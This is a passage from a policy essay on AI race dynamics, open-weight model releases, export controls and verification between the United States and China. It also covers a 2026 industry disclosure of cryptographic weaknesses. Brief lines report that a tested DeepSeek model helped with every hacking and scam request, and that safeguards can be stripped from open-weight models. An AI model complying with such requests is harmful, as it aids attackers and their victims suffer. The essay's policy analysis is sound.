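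When m is low, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting safety, so it takes more care. A weak state that cannot see its rival's position is slower to change its behaviour. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They conclude that states should share information about capabilities early in a race, when luck matters a lot, and that secrecy is safer near the end. Bostrom similarly thought open science was mostly helpful until the last stage of a race.

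Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush, but even after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

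The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union revealed that it was slightly ahead in satellites, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme he had not been treating as urgent.

Nobody has measured m for AI. If more computing power and better methods reliably produce a better model, m may be high. Two countries a few months apart would then be in the kind of race where public knowledge does the most harm. If the military value of a small lead is doubtful, m is lower.

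### Information and gifts

Neither model fits published weights very well, because in both, information leaves capabilities unchanged. A release also gives the rival a better AI model.

Suppose the teams at 1.5 and 0.3 both already know where they stand. The leader is completely safe. If it publishes a model that lifts its rival to 1.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 70 per cent. Neither team was ever uncertain about the other, so all of the danger comes from the rival's improvement.

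In these models, a release is dangerous mainly when it helps the trailing team. A release that helps the leader can make the race safer. Suppose the teams are at 1.5 and 1.2, and the trailing team publishes methods that lift the leader to 2. The gap grows from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 20 per cent. This could happen if American laboratories with far more chips gain more from K3's methods than Moonshot does.

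### Checking that a rival is holding back

In both models the teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies risk a disaster whenever the more capable of their AIs gets ahead of it. Unless that risk is low, both do better if both keep to the safe pace than if both race. But a company may do better still by racing while its rival holds back, if the rival is slow to notice and respond.

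Each company can see only the models its rival has deployed, which are out of date. Suppose a company that races adds one unit of capability a year, the safe pace is half a unit a year, and new models stay hidden for six months. If one company cheats by racing while the other keeps to the safe pace, it gains a lead of a quarter of a unit before its rival notices. The rival can never close that gap, because both companies then race at full speed.

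If the risk of disaster is low enough, the companies race however much they can see of each other's work. If it is high enough, they can both hold back even when new models take a long time to become visible. At risk levels in between, restraint is possible only if new models become visible quickly. Racing is also a stable outcome in the model whatever the delay, so transparency can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

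This explains much of the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues. If rivals choose only once, they can use what they know about each other to judge how careful they can be without losing the race. If they can respond to each other's choices, they can also use it to catch cheating, which gives both a reason not to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Publishing weights would help only if developers published their best models promptly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as the research organisation METR, could reveal internal progress earlier without anyone having to publish a model.

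States may refuse such access because inspectors would see too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms.

Suppose a state no longer benefits from cheating if inspectors would catch it at least 60 per cent of the time. An agreement is possible if the state can safely accept inspections that would catch 80 per cent of cheating, but not if it can safely accept only those that would catch 40 per cent, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement.

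In one of their examples, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, partly because the office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. He feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Washington took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in the 1987 treaty banning their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when their own government decided it could not accept such inspections at American factories. The treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

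Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and hard to tell apart from civilian products. AI has all three features. An inspector checking that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also see trade secrets and military work on the same machines.

Published weights meet neither requirement well. A rival learns almost nothing from them about what else a state is training, but gets a model it can use and search for flaws that might also affect military systems built on that model. The chips Gomes proposes, which would prove the size of a training run without revealing the model, are much more like the missile sensor.

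### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect America's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

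The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies abroad and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had told the operators of those networks to speed up the same change. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US offices said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

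Neither the companies nor the government has said which systems are affected, so anything more that a rival concludes is inference. China, for example, could reasonably infer three things:

- Such discoveries are within reach of current AI. Two companies succeeded separately, so luck is an unlikely explanation, and a Chinese laboratory might succeed too.
- The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or sign a message. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards as the remedy, and public-key methods are what those standards mainly replace.
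- The weaknesses probably matter in practice. In July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company had published attacks on two other algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. This time it kept the methods secret.

The NSA's advice is a weaker clue. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency told operators to list their public-key algorithms, digital signatures and the checks that protect firmware (the basic software built into devices). But any move to post-quantum cryptography would involve a similar list. A deadline was also approaching, since new equipment for national security systems has to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption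 Concerns*.

China would have to guess how serious the weaknesses are. They might let an attacker read messages within hours, or they might only slightly reduce the computation needed for an attack that is still impractical. It would also have to guess how long Washington has known about the weaknesses and whether American spies are already using them. A cautious government would assume that the Americans can read its messages, including old ones they may have recorded.

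The companies could settle some of this without publishing a method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack that runs in a few hours, because they can watch it recover keys and sign messages they choose. The companies could let an outsider supply a message and return it with a forged signature. Like the missile sensor, this would prove that the attack works without showing how, although it would reveal which algorithm was weak. This would not work for an attack that is still too slow to carry out, and Green notes that experts find such attacks harder to check even with the details.

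The companies and the government could have said nothing at all, or published everything. The table compares those choices with what they did.

| Choice | What a rival state learns | Who could exploit the weaknesses | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full silence | Nothing, unless it finds or steals the results | The US government, and anyone who makes the same discovery | Upgrade at the old pace |
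| The December announcement | That the weaknesses exist, and roughly where | The same groups, perhaps joined sooner by rivals who now know to look | Hurry, without knowing exactly what is weak |
| Full publication | Everything the companies know | Anyone with enough skill and computing power | Repair the right systems first, with attackers already at work |

Full publication would end China's uncertainty about the weaknesses, but it would also reveal them to attackers before every system could be repaired. Some equipment cannot be updated and has to be replaced, and federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the move. If the attacks were practical, criminals and spies could use them throughout that time and read any vulnerable messages they had already stored. In a crisis, each government might feel pressure to use the weaknesses before the other repaired its systems.

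Full silence would give China no hint and no new reason for alarm, but it would also give banks and hospitals no new reason to hurry. If Chinese researchers then made the same discovery and also kept quiet, each government could be reading the other's messages while believing that only it could. The first to find out would have good reason to suspect that the other had exploited the weaknesses for years.

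The announcement avoids the worst of both if the attacks are hard to rediscover, but it still adds to the pressure to race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, two separate successes suggest that effort reliably produces results, which makes the race look more decisive, while China still doesn't know how far behind it is. A state that relied on sabotage to stop dangerous projects would also have learned of this one too late to prevent the discovery.

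The announcement also gives China some evidence about American intentions. It warned Chinese defenders along with everybody else, and if they replace their old cryptography, American spies will lose whatever access the weaknesses gave them. A government that mainly wanted to exploit the discovery would have had reason to keep it secret. But American officials may have expected others to find the weaknesses soon, and their spies could still exploit any unrepaired system.

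## Can releases be limited or withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

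No government could withdraw Kimi K3, because the people who downloaded it run their own copies. A government can still make those copies harder to use and try to control what its own companies publish next.

### What a government still controls

| What a government can control | How | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Future versions | Require a licence or a safety test before its own companies publish | Models already published, and foreign developers |
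| Chips | Restrict sales and rentals | Chips already installed, and models that need very few |
| Hosting | Order cloud companies and download sites to drop a model | Private copies, and hosts in other countries |
| Domestic use | Ban a model, or make companies disclose that they use it | Foreigners, criminals, and companies that don't know what their software contains |
| Government purchasing | Refuse to buy products built on the model | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |

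These controls work best on very large models and law-abiding companies. Few organisations own the hardware K3 needs, so most American customers pay a hosting company to run it. The US government could order American hosts to stop running it.

Small models are much harder to control because people can run them on their own computers, where an order to cloud companies would have no effect. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty laptops due on sale this autumn will be able to run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, about the size of the larger gpt-oss model.

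### The exemption for published technology

American export law widens the gap between hosted and published models. It restricts technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners but exempts published technology, meaning anything the public can obtain and freely pass on. The exemption makes sense for a physics textbook, because requiring a licence to send one to Beijing would achieve nothing when anyone there can buy a copy.

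The January 2025 rule on closed weights kept the exemption. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*). The Commerce Department never enforced the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026).

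Gomes calls the exemption a paradox because the US government built an elaborate system of controls that do not cover most open AI development. A company that sells a foreign bank access to a powerful model may need a licence, as Anthropic found. The exemption would apply if the company instead published the weights for anyone to download, including the bank.

Congress could remove the exemption for the most dangerous weights, but that would mainly bind American developers. American export law has little power over what Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish from China.

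### Washington's options against Chinese models

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Anyone supplying controlled American technology to a foreign organisation on the list needs a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. But the list mainly restricts what a company can receive, so it would affect Moonshot's dealings with American suppliers more than it would affect a Texas start-up that already has K3's weights. By July 2026 officials were also discussing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them.

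About a week after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. He opposed an outright ban because Chinese models were cheap, ran on a company's own hardware and had just helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in. He also cited an anonymous source close to the administration, who claimed that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

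Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signers ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions.

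The letter's signers argue that distillation is a common technique and that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or Kimi, although *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the think tank CEPA, describes the signers as rejecting the charge that Kimi contains stolen material. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still want to keep Chinese models out of the Pentagon.

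Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies signed at first, and OpenAI joined within days. Nvidia's copy now lists more than 200 names, including Amazon, which had not signed in July.

Many of the signers make money when models are free. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, CoreWeave and Together AI charge for hosting them, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that build on them. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. SpaceX owns the maker of Cursor, a coding tool whose Composer 2 model began as a version of Kimi. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did. Their interest is less obvious, since free models compete with the closed ones they sell, though both also publish open models.

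Some critics of the letter opposed a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should still meet the safety requirements that closed ones face. CNAS (2026) focuses more on the risks of Chinese models, citing a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But a determined attacker can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too.

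The administration has so far threatened more than it has done. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

In November Trump administration officials were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without angering industry or Beijing, and that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Two House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies that use Chinese AI. In September Reuters found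 that the government was itself using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations on a federal website.

A disclosure rule works only if companies know what they are using. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model that the government helped fund, and found that it was a version of DeepSeek V3.

### China's draft export controls

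Beijing has more direct power over future releases because the companies that publish the strongest open models are Chinese. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the release of K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Webster also warns against treating Xi's praise of open source in July as a promise. In the same speech Xi called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and China's rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead Beijing to restrict them.

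On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. In recent years the catalogue has mostly covered industries in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earths and battery materials. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a leading model's weights, source code, architecture design or training techniques. This would apply to any model that meets at least one of three thresholds.

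| Threshold | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None (the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| Among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Unclear, since the draft names no ranking body |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, whose size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability.

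The size threshold is better suited to Chinese models than the compute threshold, because companies that are short of chips often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. This lets them build a very large model with comparatively little computation. They could still stay under the size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ministry denies that it wants to end open releases. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson says that the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain, an exemption similar to the American one. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source work, so a company could go ahead once it had registered the export. Beijing would then have advance notice of a release and could legally stop it by withholding the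 licence.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, before the ministry had collected any comments on the draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim system has not stopped releases.

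The draft rule may even speed up releases because, as ChinaTalk notes, it will not cover anything companies publish before it becomes final. The ministry allowed a month for comments, until mid-November, and registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, but is not cutting it off now. The automatic licences fit Thorbecke's reading, as long as the ministry keeps granting them.

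### If the releases stopped

Countries that have built on another state's models seem likely to lose the most if releases were limited or withdrawn. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Most of the national models with a disclosed base are adapted from foreign open-weight models.

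American companies supply three-fifths of those foreign models. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of 25 projects, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Chinese technology appears in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The true number is probably higher because the count omits Japan, where the government helped fund Rakuten's model and another built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even so, American companies would affect more national models if they stopped publishing than Chinese companies would.

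Egypt's copy of Qwen would still work if Alibaba stopped publishing. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no such protection in June. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists Washington's erratic decisions about access among the obstacles to its plan to export American AI.

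Egypt would lose Alibaba's updates, however, so flaws that attackers found in the model would go unfixed and it would fall further behind every month. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without. In this comparison, the free model gives the supplier a way into the country, which later depends on the system around the model.

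But a model is much easier to replace than a telephone network. The Atlantic Council stresses that people who run open weights on their own hardware keep control of the model and their data. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* adds that they can choose when to change models and take their accumulated work to another provider. A ministry that switched would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests but could reuse the data it had collected for them.

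A country that lost access to new Chinese models would also need a replacement. The best American open models are only a few months behind the Chinese ones, so it could switch to slightly older technology. This makes Beijing's threat to withhold new models fairly weak. The threat would be much stronger if American companies also stopped releasing open models. Countries would then have to rely on existing copies, smaller developers such as Mistral, or their own models. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

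Beijing has more leverage over people who have not downloaded the weights. Its draft counts deploying a covered model overseas as an export, and Zhipu, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud. A company that only rents access to a Chinese service is in much the same position as Anthropic's customers were in June.

CNAS finds that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, partly because countries fear being cut off by foreign suppliers. These models are too weak to change the balance between the United States and China.

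A sudden end to Chinese releases could do more harm by leaving Washington to guess why they had stopped. Beijing might have acted because of a safety scare, to gain a bargaining chip, or because its newest model had military uses. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A halt that Beijing announced in advance, with its reasons, would be less alarming than one that American officials discovered during a crisis.

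### Shared tests before release

Both governments say they fear what criminals and terrorists could do with powerful AI. The Chinese ministry justified its draft partly by citing the danger that non-state actors might obtain AI that writes malicious code by itself. The two countries could therefore agree to limit releases while competing in other areas.

Özcan and colleagues propose that a risk assessment before publication should determine how openly a developer releases a model. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing would also need China to take part. Neither proposal requires the two governments to trust each other's laboratories much, because published weights make cheating easy to detect.

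Washington and Beijing could agree on a set of tests of AI models' hacking and biology capabilities. Each would run the tests on its own companies' models after removing the safeguards. Developers could publish the weights of a model that scored below an agreed limit, along with its scores, but would have to keep the weights of any other model private. The other government could then download the published weights and repeat the tests, so a false score would soon come to light. British and American institutes already test Chinese models in this way, without Beijing's help.

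This largely avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections good enough to catch cheating also expose a state's secrets. The inspectors would see only what the company had already made public. Cheating would also bring little military advantage, because the rival would receive the forbidden model at the same time. The main reason to cheat would be commercial, since a company could win users with a model that its competitors were not allowed to match.

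However, detection would come too late to stop that release, so the agreement would have to deter cheating through penalties, such as a ban on hosting the company's later models. A model could also pass its tests and become dangerous months later, when somebody found a better way to fine-tune it. And French, Japanese and other developers would have to follow the same rules, or the forbidden capabilities would appear elsewhere.

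The most serious drawback is that limits on release could push the best work into secrecy. A laboratory whose model failed the tests would still have it, and could sell access to it or offer it to the army. Suppose a government believes that its rival's best model lies between 0 and 2 on a scale of capability, and the agreed limit is 1. A published model can show at most that the rival has reached 1, which leaves one point of uncertainty. If hidden models might later reach 4, releases would still stop at 1, and the uncertainty would grow to three points.

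The two governments could agree to exchange scores for unpublished models as well. But neither could check the other's scores by downloading the weights, so they would need inspectors inside the laboratories or verification hardware of the kind Gomes proposes.
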